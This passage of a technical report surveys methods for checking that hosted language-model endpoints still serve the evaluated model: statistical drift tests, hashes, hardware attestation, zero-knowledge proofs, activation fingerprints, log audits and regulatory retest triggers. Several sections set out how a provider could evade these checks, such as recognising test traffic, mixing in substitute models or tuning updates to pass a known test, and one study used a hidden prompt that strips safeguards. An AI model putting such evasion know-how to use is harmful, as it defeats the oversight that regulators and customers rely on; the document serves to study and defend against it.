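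Eight changes in 23 days would be about 2.4 per endpoint per year, almost three times the rate in the log probability survey. The studies covered different endpoints, and eight cases are too few to give a precise rate. The trial counted a change only if the answers stayed on one side of the threshold for at least four days and then on the other side for as long, so it would have missed a fault that lasted an afternoon.

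The method may be hard to use on the most capable models. The search on 131 endpoints left out any that cost more than $0.50 per million tokens on average. It failed on two endpoints because the host hid the model's reasoning, including the first output token. Anthropic's newer models also accept only temperature 1, at which a near tie gives no special advantage.

### Checking against a local copy

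If the weights are public, a tester can run a local copy of the model and check whether the endpoint's answers look typical of it. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send each of 100 prompts to the endpoint once and to the local copy 100 times. They score every answer by how far down its tokens appear in the local model's list of most probable next tokens. For each prompt, they then calculate the share of local answers that scored lower than the endpoint's answer.

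If the two models are the same, these shares should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The test measures how far they are from an even spread:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ_i ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r_i)²

Here r_1 to r_n are the shares in ascending order. With four prompts, shares of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 give 0.02, while 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give 0.61. The larger value would suggest that the endpoint's answers are too surprising to have come from the local model.

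Zhu and colleagues simulated a provider that secretly sends a share of requests to an altered model, and averaged the test's power over all shares from 0 to 100%. When the altered model had a hidden system prompt designed to remove its safeguards, the average power was 86% to 90%. For 4-bit quantized versions it was 39% to 64%. For 8-bit versions of two of the three models it was about 5%, no better than the test's false alarm rate, so a provider could switch those two models to 8-bit weights with little risk that this test would catch it.

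### Access and cost

The table compares the methods at the settings used in these studies. The AUC for B3IT comes from the extended benchmark, which has more models and smaller changes, so it is not strictly comparable with the other two. Zhu and colleagues did not use either version of the benchmark.

| Method | What the tester needs | New requests for a full check | AUC on small changes | Published cost of a year's monitoring |
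|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Text of the answers | 250 | 0.670 | $146 |
| Log probability tracking | Log probabilities | 10 | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| B3IT | Low temperature and a visible first token | 15 | 0.90 | $2.20 |
| Rank-based uniformity test | A local copy of the weights | 100 | Not tested | Not reported |

The costs also rest on different assumptions. The number of tokens per test implies that the $0.14 for log probability tracking pays for one request an hour, so ten new samples take ten hours to collect. The $2.20 for B3IT pays for all 15 requests every hour. With a full set of new requests each hour, log probability tracking would cost about $1.40 a year and Model Equality Testing about $1,460. The costs of log probability tracking and B3IT are trivial for a regulator, so the choice between log probabilities and border inputs should depend on what the endpoint allows.

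### False alarms

Frequent testing makes false alarms a serious problem. A year has 8,760 hours, so hourly tests at the 5% level would raise

8,760 × 0.05 = 438

false alarms a year on an endpoint that never changes. To expect only one, the tester has to set the level at 1/8,760, or about 0.01%. Daily tests at 5% would still give 18 false alarms a year.

Real changes are much rarer, averaging 0.86 per endpoint per year in the survey. At that rate, a tester using the 5% level would get about one real alarm for every 500 false ones. If the test were strict enough to give only one false alarm a year and still caught every real change, 46% of its alarms would be real. An alarm from even a strict monitor is therefore not enough to accuse a provider of changing a model.

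A stricter significance level also makes changes harder to detect. For a test statistic that follows a normal distribution, moving from 5% to 0.01% means a change must be about 1.7 times as large to have the same 80% chance of detection, or the tester must collect about 2.8 times as many samples. A permutation test also needs far more than 10,000 shuffles to estimate such a small p-value reliably.

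Testing in two stages usually requires fewer queries. Hourly tests at the 1% level would raise about 88 false alarms a year. Retesting after each alarm with new answers, again at the 1% level, should leave fewer than one a year. This works only if the errors in the two tests are independent. Both tests use the same reference answers, so the reference sample should be large, and the second test should be run on another day in case a temporary disturbance caused the alarm.

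These calculations assume that an unchanged model produces exactly the same distribution of answers every time, which isn't true of real servers. When Zhu and colleagues ran the same Llama model on two types of GPU, Model Equality Testing raised an alarm in 14% of trials and their own test in 9%, although both should have done so in 5%. With enough samples, a test would detect such harmless differences almost every time, which is a reason to require a minimum size of change as well as a low p-value. In their survey, Chauvin and colleagues set such a minimum, but judged each result against the endpoint's past variation instead of using a p-value.

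The survey also compared each day's responses with those of the day before. This works well for finding the hour of a sudden change, but a provider that replaced a model gradually over several weeks might never trigger an alarm. A regulator wants to know whether the model is still the one that was evaluated, so the monitor should also compare new responses with a fixed sample from the time of the evaluation.

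### Changes that escape detection

Small adapter updates were hard to detect with any of the methods that Chauvin and colleagues tested on TinyChange. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains while leaving the original weights unchanged, and LoRA is the most common technique. In one small model, 256 steps of LoRA training moved the weights about as far as a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. Larger adapter updates are easier to detect. Zhu and colleagues used a learning rate 100 times as high, and their test detected the change during the first pass through 500 training examples.

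A test based on the first token can also miss changes that appear later in an answer. Chauvin and colleagues give the example of a provider that shortens answers at busy times by making the model more likely to stop. They think such cases are rare, because most changes to a model also affect its first token.

That argument is weaker for safeguards, because changes to the weights tend to affect answers on every subject, while a change to a classifier may affect only the requests it is meant to block. If a provider loosened a classifier that blocks dangerous biology questions, the answer to the letter "x" and the continuation of a Wikipedia passage would stay the same. A tester who relies on a result about refusals therefore needs to test with requests that the safeguards should block and similar harmless ones that they should allow.

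### Providers that evade a test

A provider that wants to hide a change can try to recognise the test. An account that sends the letter "x" every hour is easy to spot, and the provider could send it saved log probabilities or keep serving it the old model. Chauvin and colleagues think this is risky because inconsistencies could show up elsewhere, and being caught would damage the provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. The rank-based test is harder to recognise because it uses real users' questions and sends each only once, but Zhu and colleagues have not tested it against a provider that knows how it works.

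Mixing models is another way to avoid detection. If a provider sends a share q of requests to a different model, the distance in Model Equality Testing is q² times the distance for a complete replacement, so replacing the model for 10% of requests produces only 1% of the full distance. Accidental mixing has the same effect. At its peak, Anthropic's routing bug sent 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to misconfigured servers, which would have produced less than 3% of the distance between the correct and misconfigured servers.

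According to Zhu and colleagues, a 2025 study by Will Cai and colleagues showed that providers can escape detection by quantizing a model, substituting another model at random, or evading benchmarks. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) summarises the study as concluding that software-only methods are unreliable against subtle substitutions. Researchers continue to propose new tests, as in *API-TAIL* and *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (both October 2026). But statistical tests are best suited to finding accidental or careless changes. Proof that holds against a determined provider requires the provider's cooperation, through cryptography or special hardware.

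Providers can also obstruct monitoring without intending to. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models for requests made through the gateway OpenRouter, though not through its own API. A monitor that requested one token stopped working. Paying for 16 tokens would raise the cost of hourly log probability tracking to only about $1.70 a year, but the record would have a gap until someone changed the script.

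### Terms of service

Monitoring may also break the provider's rules. Abraham and Bucknall counted six developers' terms as restricting benchmarking. Cohere's terms prohibit using its service for "benchmarking or competitive purposes". The other five developers, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI, restrict using their services to develop competing products, in language that could extend to benchmarking. Together AI, one of the hosts in the study, prohibits "competitive analysis or benchmarking".

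The broader clauses may not apply to a university that checks whether a model has changed, because it is not building a competitor. But a provider can close an account more easily than a researcher can contest the decision. In July 2025, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to its API under such a clause, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI is a direct competitor, so the case is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat an academic monitor.

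Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for good-faith testing by researchers and auditors. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a set period. A provider that knows about tests in advance could evade them more easily, so a regulator should let testers report afterwards. Until the safe harbour exists, a regulator that depends on outside monitoring should get the provider's written permission for it.

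### What an alarm means

An alarm is evidence that the distribution of answers has changed. The cause could be new weights, a different system prompt, a software update or another type of chip, and the test can't distinguish between them. An alarm also doesn't mean that the provider has switched models. *Referential Security* points out that an endpoint's behaviour can change while the provider considers the model the same.

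The size of the statistic is also a poor guide to how much a change matters. When Zhu and colleagues tested a Mistral model hosted by Hugging Face, Model Equality Testing raised an alarm in every trial. The host was leaving out the space at the beginning of each answer, and once the researchers put it back, the alarm rate fell to 21%. A change that made a model slightly more willing to answer dangerous questions could barely affect the statistic but matter a great deal.

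The tester can narrow down the cause with a few checks. If several models on the same platform changed in the same hour, new serving software is more likely than retraining. A new system fingerprint on the same day would support that explanation without proving it, and the provider's changelog may identify the cause. These checks don't show whether an evaluation result still holds. To find that out for the invented model X, the tester would have to rerun the 200 tasks and compare the scores with the saved ones.

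## Proving which model was served

Outsiders need the provider's cooperation to establish which weights produced an answer. According to the page of the *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), proving which version is running is technically tractable with current methods and would let an auditor check whether that version is the one third parties evaluated.

### A hash of the weights

The provider can give the regulator a cryptographic hash of the weight files at the time of the evaluation. Replicate's hashes already identify versions in this way. The hash doesn't reveal the weights, and nobody can feasibly construct different files with the same hash, so the provider cannot pass off another version as the one evaluators tested if a dispute arises later.

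However, a hash only identifies files. A provider could keep the files that match the lodged hash on a disk while serving customers a cheaper model. Attaching the hash to every response would not help, because any program can copy it.

The evaluation has the same gap. Unless someone confirmed that the hashed weights produced the test answers, the hash may belong to a different snapshot than the one tested. A complete chain of custody therefore links the hash to both the test answers and the answers that customers receive.

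An honest provider can also fail a simple hash comparison, because converting the weights to eight-bit numbers or rearranging the files for another type of chip changes the hash. The provider should register a hash for every form of the weights it serves.

### Attestation from trusted hardware

Some chips can produce a signed statement, called an attestation, about the software they are running. The manufacturer installs a private key in the chip. When the machine starts, the hardware hashes the software it loads, and that software can then hash the weights. The chip signs these hashes together with a random number chosen by the verifier, so the provider can't reuse an old statement. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key and compares the hashes with the expected ones.

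Attestation proves that one machine is running the right software and weights, but a router could still send most requests elsewhere. The attested software can address this by creating its own signing key inside protected memory and signing each response together with the request. Customers can then check the signature to confirm that the response came from that software.

According to Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, the customer still has to trust the chip manufacturer's root keys, its firmware, and the chip's resistance to side channels, which are leaks through signals such as timing or power use. Someone independent also has to read the approved software, because a program that forwards requests to another model could pass the hash check. Song adds that the method ties a provider to particular GPUs and does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. If so, a company that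 serves one model on several kinds of chip could attest only part of its traffic.

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues consider trusted hardware promising because it slows a model down much less than cryptographic proofs do. Providers also have reasons to adopt it. A company can encrypt its weights and release the key only to machines with the expected hashes, which makes theft harder. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents confidential inference as a way to protect both model weights and users' data.

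### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the chip. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, which fixes them like a hash but is suited to proofs. The provider can then prove that the committed weights give a particular answer to a particular prompt. Anyone with the commitment can check the proof without seeing the weights.

Checking takes less work than repeating the calculation because the verifier can use random tests. Suppose a provider claims that C is the product of two matrices A and B, each with n rows and n columns. The verifier picks a random vector r and tests whether

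A(Br) = Cr

This test takes about 3n² multiplications, while recomputing the product directly takes n³. For n = 4,096, the test needs about 1,400 times fewer multiplications. If the matrix entries are integers modulo a prime p, a false C passes with a probability of at most 1/p. Proof systems for language models apply related tests to the whole calculation and use the commitment in place of the matrices.

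The proofs used to be very slow to produce. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 986 seconds to commit to a model with 13 billion weights and 803 seconds to prove one forward pass. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) gives 803 seconds as the time needed to check a proof, which is probably a misreading. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM on a model with seven billion weights and found that proving took 388 seconds and checking took 2.4 seconds.

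Two systems published in November 2026 are much faster. Anthropic built one, FlashProve, with academic and industry collaborators (Help Net Security, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, 2026). *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents the other.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick: 400 billion weights, about 17 billion used per token | Qwen2.5-32B: 32 billion weights |
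| Longest text proved | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens a second | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds |
| GPU time compared with running the model | About 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of a proof | 18.78 MB for 1,024 tokens | About 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check on an ordinary processor | 17 to 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

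The two overhead ratios have different baselines, so they don't show that Sable has lower overhead. FlashProve's developers compared it with vLLM running the model in eight-bit format, and Solberg compared Sable with his own serving software. FlashProve reaches its speed by proving 24 requests together, and each batch takes nearly four minutes.

Both systems generate proofs for a version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic, because floating-point results depend on the order of addition. Its answers often differ from the ordinary version's. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies from ordinary floating-point software matched FlashProve's whole-number model at every token. Solberg cites a test in which the two versions' top-ranked tokens differed at 6.8% of positions. At that rate, fewer than one in a thousand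 replies of 100 tokens would match throughout, so a mismatch is not evidence of fraud.

A provider that wanted exact proofs would therefore have to serve the whole-number version, and evaluators would have to test it. Solberg found that converting two Qwen3 models changed their scores by at most 1.6 points on the general-knowledge test MMLU and 1.7 points on GSM8K. Even differences this small could move a model with a true rate of 51% below the regulator's 50% threshold.

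A valid proof may also cover less than the full answer. FlashProve checks one token by default. In an optional mode it checks every token of a reply, but by a looser rule, and it does not verify random sampling. Sable covers every generated token, the random draws and where the answer stops. However, Solberg warns that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights, so Sable suits only open-weight models for now.

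Ticong notes that customers must get the commitment from a party they trust to vouch for the model's identity. That party could be a regulator that received the commitment when the model was evaluated. Anthropic has not announced plans to use FlashProve in its commercial services.

Researchers have also tried proving only a random part of each calculation. In the method of *Towards Verifiable AI*, the provider commits to all the intermediate values and then reveals a few that the verifier picks. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds and checking 12.4, but each proof also reveals some of the weights. Song's FlashProve-Next hides the weights and works with ordinary floating-point serving. If a share σ of the calculation is wrong and the proof covers k random pieces, the chance of catching it is

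1 − (1 − σ)^k

Song's default setting guarantees detection only when a provider replaces at least half of an answer's tokens, so a provider could replace just under half in every answer and still pass. Lowering the limit to 10% raises the number of pieces from 315 to 2,073. Both numbers are high because the provider could generate proofs in private and publish only one that passes. FlashProve-Next is a single-author preprint, and one of its main tests took 450 seconds of GPU time to prove a response from a model with only 0.6 billion weights.

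### Activation fingerprints

TOPLOC is a method that needs much less computation, but the verifier must have the weights. While generating an answer, the provider saves a fingerprint of the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes. For every 32 tokens, the software takes the 128 largest numbers from the last layer and encodes them in 258 bytes. Ong and colleagues chose the largest numbers because rounding errors affect them least.

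To check an answer, the verifier runs the prompt and the finished answer through the reference weights. This is faster than generating the answer because the model can process all the tokens at once instead of one by one. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a paper on a model trained on computers that its developers did not control, reports that checking is up to 100 times faster than generation.

The verifier then compares the 128 numbers with the saved ones, allowing for rounding. One rule rejects the answer if more than 38 of them differ in their exponent, the part of a floating-point number that sets its scale. In honest runs on other GPUs or attention software, at most 28 exponents differed. At least 67 differed when Ong and colleagues secretly added instructions to the prompt, and at least 125 differed when they used a different model. The method made no errors in these tests.

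Those were large changes, but Ong and colleagues report only a small margin between eight-bit and 16-bit calculations, and they expect slight fine-tuning to be much harder to detect. A provider can also evade the method by generating the answer with a small model, then running the text through the large one to get a valid fingerprint, because the fingerprint proves that the right weights processed the text but not that they generated it. This saves less money than outright substitution, since the provider still has to run the large model once over every answer.

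### Re-running logged requests

An auditor can also take requests from the provider's log and rerun them on the reference weights. An exact comparison of the outputs works only with batch-invariant serving, the same software and the same type of chip. Otherwise, rounding differences would make honest providers fail, so the auditor needs to allow a tolerance.

Karvonen and colleagues developed such a check, Token-DiFR. The auditor feeds in the logged answer and asks at each position which token the reference model would have chosen next, given the logged text so far. One early difference therefore doesn't make the rest of the answer look wrong. Many serving programs sample by adding a random number to each token's logit and taking the highest total. If the log includes the seed, the auditor can recreate those random numbers. The score at each position is

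d = (ℓ_v + T g_v) − (ℓ_c + T g_c)

Here v is the token the auditor chose, c is the token in the log, ℓ is a logit, g is a random number and T is the temperature. Suppose the auditor's totals are 2.30 for "know" and 2.29 for "have", and the provider returned "have". The gap is 0.01, which rounding could easily cause, but a gap of 3 would be suspicious. The auditor averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the range seen on machines known to run the model as claimed.

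In tests on three open-weight models, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. At a 98% match rate, only about 13% of 100-token answers from an honest provider would match completely, so the tolerance is necessary. Token-DiFR detected four-bit weights almost perfectly (an AUC above 0.999) within 300 tokens. Detecting that the model's cached values were stored in eight-bit format was harder and typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. When honest providers used several types of GPU, the standard score could not reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 on one of the models.

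The seed makes cheating harder. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a provider that used four-bit weights and adjusted the temperature until its answers looked as probable as the original model's, which defeated a test based on average probability but not Token-DiFR. Token-DiFR adds no work to ordinary serving, but the provider has to keep the seeds and let the auditor replicate its sampling code. Another version they built compares compressed activations, and it detected four-bit weights from two tokens.

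### An audit of 300 requests

Suppose a provider sends 1% of requests to another model and an auditor checks 300 requests at random. If every check is reliable, the chance of finding at least one substitution is

1 − (1 − 0.01)^300 ≈ 95%

The table shows how many requests the auditor has to check for a 95% chance of catching at least one substitution, including when the check catches only 80% of substitutions.

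| Share of requests substituted | Checks needed if each is reliable | Checks needed if each catches 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 36 |
| 1% | 299 | 373 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,744 |

False alarms add up here as they do in hourly monitoring. At the 1% false-alarm rate that Karvonen and colleagues used, an honest provider would have a 95% chance of at least one false alarm in 300 checks. To keep that chance below 5% for the whole audit, the rate for each check has to be below about 0.017%. The auditor can instead retest each suspicious case on the same type of chip that served the original request. A few dozen tokens may be too little evidence for Token-DiFR, so activation fingerprints would suit short answers better.

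The sample has to come from real traffic because, as Cai and colleagues note, a provider could recognise test questions and send only those to the genuine model. In a random audit of the log, the provider doesn't know which requests the auditor will check. The provider should also lodge a hash of each day's log before the auditor draws the sample, so that it can't replace entries afterwards. To test whether the log is accurate, the auditor can send some requests from ordinary accounts and check that the exact answers appear in it.

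A single sample of all traffic can miss a problem in one product. If the API handles 5% of requests and the provider serves a different model for a tenth of those, only 0.5% of all traffic is affected, and 300 checks have a 78% chance of finding a substitution. Checking 300 API requests instead would almost certainly find one. A regulator whose rule applies to every product should therefore require a separate sample from each.

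### What each method proves

| Method | What it proves | Who can check it | What the checker has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash lodged at the evaluation | Which weight files the provider committed to | Anyone who later receives the files | The provider, for everything about serving |
| Attestation with signed responses | Approved software and weights produced the answer | Anyone with the expected hashes | The chip maker and whoever reviewed the software |
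| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed weights give the tokens checked | Anyone with the commitment | The proof system and the source of the commitment |
| Activation fingerprint | The reference weights processed the text | A holder of the weights | That the same model also wrote the text |
| Re-running with the seed | The answer is within tolerance of what the reference weights would produce | A holder of the weights, prompts and seeds | The log and the tolerance |

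None of these methods automatically covers the whole deployed system. In the invented example, model X scores 43% with its safety classifiers and 55% without them. If the provider switched the classifiers off, the success rate would rise above the threshold, but every answer could still come with a valid proof of model X's weights. FlashProve-Next commits to hidden system prompts and the sampling rule but not to external classifiers. TOPLOC can detect an altered system prompt only if the verifier knows the correct one. Attestation could cover all these parts if the attested software included the router, the classifiers and the prompt.

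A proof for one answer also doesn't show how the router treated other requests. To check that, the auditor needs the complete log, including refusals and requests that went to a fallback model.

### Private data and the reference copy

Re-running real requests exposes users' conversations to the auditor, and the reference weights are among a company's most valuable secrets. Zero-knowledge proofs address part of this. FlashProve hides the weights but not the model's architecture. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that the time taken to generate a proof could leak information about the weights. When requests are re-run, the auditor's program could run inside attested hardware and release only the results, so that nobody reads the conversations.

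The provider can hold the reference copy most easily, because the weights never leave its data centre. The auditor would need to check the copy against the lodged hash before every audit, and either control the machine that runs it or get attestation from that machine. A regulator could hold the copy itself, but it would need expensive hardware and security strong enough to stop a determined thief. A cloud company that already hosts the model has both, though it often has a commercial interest in the provider. A reasonable compromise is to keep an encrypted copy with an independent custodian and require both the provider and the regulator to release the key. The custodian should also store the serving software and the calibration results, since the tolerance depends on them.

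In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose a check that needs the weights only once. Before launch, the auditor assigns each model a secret list of words and trains a small adapter that makes the model use them slightly more often in the reasoning summaries shown to users. Later, the auditor counts those words in a summary. If a summary of a certain length normally contains 50 of them, with a standard deviation of 6, a count of 80 is strong evidence that the adapter was active. The check covers only the summary, so a cheaper model could still have written the answer.

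### Contracts, logs and inspection

A regulator could reasonably do without these proofs and instead require the provider to serve the evaluated version, keep logs and admit inspectors, with heavy penalties for false statements. Secretly substituting a model at a large company would involve many employees, any of whom could report it. Inspectors can also examine the system prompt, classifiers and router, which most proofs leave out. These measures are available now and do not require a provider to change its arithmetic or spend 70 times as much on computing.

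This evidence is weak because it comes from the company being examined. Song makes this point about signed receipts, and it also applies to logs. An inspection shows only how the system was set up on the day of the visit. Honest companies also make mistakes they don't notice. Anthropic's 2025 routing bug lasted 44 days, and a contract would not have revealed it any sooner.

Contracts and technical checks work better together. A contract can require the provider to deposit hashes, save seeds and give the auditor access to the reference copy. A monthly audit that re-runs 300 requests would then test whether the logs are accurate. For closed models in 2026, this is more practical than proving every answer, and it takes very little computing.

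## Deciding when a changed model must be tested again

Providers update hosted models more often than anyone can fully evaluate them, even when they disclose every change. A regulator therefore needs a retest trigger, a rule for which changes require a new evaluation. Europe and some American states now have such rules. Most depend on words such as "material" or "substantial", and largely leave providers to decide what those words cover.

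### One model from pretraining to retirement

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Providers must evaluate these models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, these duties began on 2 August 2025, with enforcement, including fines, from 2 August 2026. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

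The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model's life as beginning with its large pretraining run, and count everything the provider later develops from that run as the same model. On this reading, GPT-4o remained the same model through all five of OpenAI's major updates, and a quantized copy would be the same model too.

A provider can't avoid its duties by renaming a model, and it has to assess the risks continuously. But a changed model's legal status as the "same model" isn't evidence that an old test result still applies.

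The 2025 draft of the guidelines was stricter. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines* explains that a provider's own changes would have created a new model if they used more than a third of the original training compute. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the threshold in the final version applies only to downstream actors, meaning other companies that modify the model. Such a company becomes the provider of the modified model if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Exceeding the threshold is only an indication of such a change, and Technology's Legal Edge notes that the Commission will judge each case separately. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

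The AI Act defines "substantial modification" for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. It means a change that the provider did not plan for in the original conformity assessment and that affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in that assessment don't count.

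The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Systems that reach the market before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers of older systems therefore have a reason to describe their changes as minor.

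### When providers have to report a change

The EU's Code of Practice, completed in July 2025, is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the Act. According to Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, signatories must write a Model Report before releasing a model with systemic risk, explaining why its risks are acceptable. They must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that a change has "materially undermined" this explanation. If they made the change deliberately, they must finish a full risk assessment before releasing it, although they can reuse the parts of earlier assessments that still apply.

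A signatory also has to send an updated report for its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip this if a model's capabilities and behaviour haven't changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed. Between full assessments, signatories run lighter tests at "trigger points", which they choose and justify themselves. These can depend on time, training compute or user access, among other things.

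The Code's examples of relevant changes include further training, new tools and more computation per answer, but not changes to system prompts, safety classifiers, routing or serving software. Changing one of these unlisted components could still require an update if it materially alters what the model does, but a provider could argue that a classifier is not part of the model. Abraham and Bucknall find the same weakness across current frameworks, which focus on the weights even though users interact with a larger system.

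California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires developers of frontier models (those trained with more than 10^26 operations) to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law does not define "substantially modified", but large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide that a modification is substantial enough for a new report. This at least lets outsiders check whether a company follows its own rule. The report must cover the assessments the developer made, but the law does not prescribe a test. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended to follow the Californian law closely, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

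Enforcement in Europe has only begun. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as the 29th. Some requests asked about independent evaluations and monitoring after release. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

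### Compute, components and behaviour

A rule based on training compute is the easiest to apply. The provider knows the figure before it starts training, and nobody has to test anything. But compute is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour changes. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per token. A model with 100 billion weights and 50 trillion training tokens would have used

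6 × (100 × 10^9) × (50 × 10^12) = 3 × 10^25 operations

so the EU's one-third threshold would be 10^25. Fine-tuning the model on 100 million tokens takes 6 × 10^19 operations, about 170,000 times less. That could be enough to train a model to answer questions it used to refuse. The Commission itself expects few modifications to reach the threshold at present and describes it as primarily forward-looking. Changing a system prompt uses no training compute at all, yet the word limit in Claude Code's prompt lowered one evaluation score by 3%.

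A component trigger requires a new test whenever the provider changes a listed part of the system, such as the prompt or a classifier. An auditor can check compliance against the provider's internal change records. The rule can require too many tests, because it treats a corrected typo in a system prompt the same as a new set of instructions. It also depends on the provider knowing what it has changed. For example, Anthropic would probably not have logged the traffic adjustment that worsened its routing bug in August 2025 as a change to Claude.

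Measured behaviour is closest to what a regulator cares about, and it can also reveal accidental changes. However, a behavioural trigger needs enough data to separate a change from noise. Suppose a score change of more than 5 points on the invented 200-task test requires a full evaluation. With one run of each version, the difference has a standard error of 3.2 points, so an unchanged model would trigger the rule 11% of the time. Over 20 independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 91%. With five runs of each version, false alarms would be very rare, and a true change of 7 points would trigger the rule 92% of the time. But the rule would miss a true change of exactly 5 points half the time, so the threshold must be lower than the smallest change that matters.

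### Three triggers with three consequences

Abraham and Bucknall propose to combine these approaches, with a different duty for each trigger:

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large enough shift on a benchmark, a significant change in refusals, or a new dangerous capability | Repeat the full evaluation |
| Drift | A measurable shift in answers to a large set of fixed prompts | Update the documentation |
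| Component | A change to the system prompt, classifiers, retrieval, routing, tools, computation per answer or tokenizer | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

This scheme has no compute threshold. Abraham and Bucknall describe the Commission's compute threshold as an attempt to clarify "substantial modification" under Article 25 of the AI Act. That is slightly wrong, because Article 25 covers high-risk systems, while the guidelines use the threshold to decide when a downstream company becomes the provider of a general-purpose model. But they are right that the threshold misses most changes to a deployed system.

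The scheme's main attraction is that it keeps the work in proportion to the change. A provider that edits a prompt has to write a log entry, and only a shift in capability leads to weeks of testing. Abraham and Bucknall offer their numerical thresholds only as illustrations, and don't specify which behaviours matter or how much drift is acceptable.

Under the scheme, a provider must disclose a component change but doesn't have to test its effects. The provider can't know that a capability has shifted without testing, so if it loosens a classifier and never runs the benchmark afterwards, the capability trigger never operates. A regulator could close this gap by requiring a short test after each significant component change and using the result to decide whether a full evaluation is needed. The list of components also omits quantization and serving software, so changes to these would be discovered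 only if someone measured a difference in behaviour.

Abraham and Bucknall also acknowledge that providers may optimize for the tests. Suppose a provider knows the 200 tasks and adjusts each update until the score stays at 49%. The model could still improve to 56% on similar tasks that the regulator doesn't use. This can happen unintentionally, because engineers who repeatedly discard versions that fail a known test will select for versions that pass it.

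They suggest rotating the tests or giving qualified outsiders private ones, and concede that neither would eliminate the problem. Private tasks are also expensive, because the provider sees each one as soon as an evaluator uses it, and it may then need replacing. A regulator that wanted 200 fresh tasks for each of 12 updates a year would need 2,400. Signatories of the EU Code promise not to train on independent evaluators' tests without permission, which reduces the risk if they keep the promise. Keeping a fixed set for comparison over time and adding a smaller fresh set for each update would cost less than replacing every task.

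### Tests by the companies that use a model

A regulator's tests can't cover every product built on a model. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose that each company deploying a model decide for itself whether to accept an update. The company writes a "production contract", a list of measurable requirements for its own application. It then groups its tests by type of risk and runs each test several times. A "compatibility gate" compares the results with the contract and holds the update for review if any group falls short.

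Their example is an assistant that writes code for company servers. It must pass more than 95% of tests on database code, produce correctly formatted output every time and have no security violations. Separate requirements prevent an improvement in one group of tests from hiding a failure in another. If an update raised the database score from 96% to 99% but broke the formatting in a tenth of outputs, the average score might look acceptable even though billing software that reads the output had stopped working.

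The evidence that this works is thin. Chishti and colleagues wrote 25 prompts and ran each three to five times on seven Claude models through the web interface. Database and login code remained stable across the models, while formatted output varied more. The study mostly compared different models, not updates of one model. In one case, a function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. They take this as a sign of a silent infrastructure change, but chance alone could explain it. If each of 25 prompts has a 95% chance of passing, there is a 72% chance that at least one will fail on a given day.

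Chishti and colleagues admit that they chose their thresholds by intuition. A requirement of 100% becomes stricter as more answers are tested. A model that formats 99% of its answers correctly would pass a test of 20 answers 82% of the time, but a test of 300 only 5% of the time.

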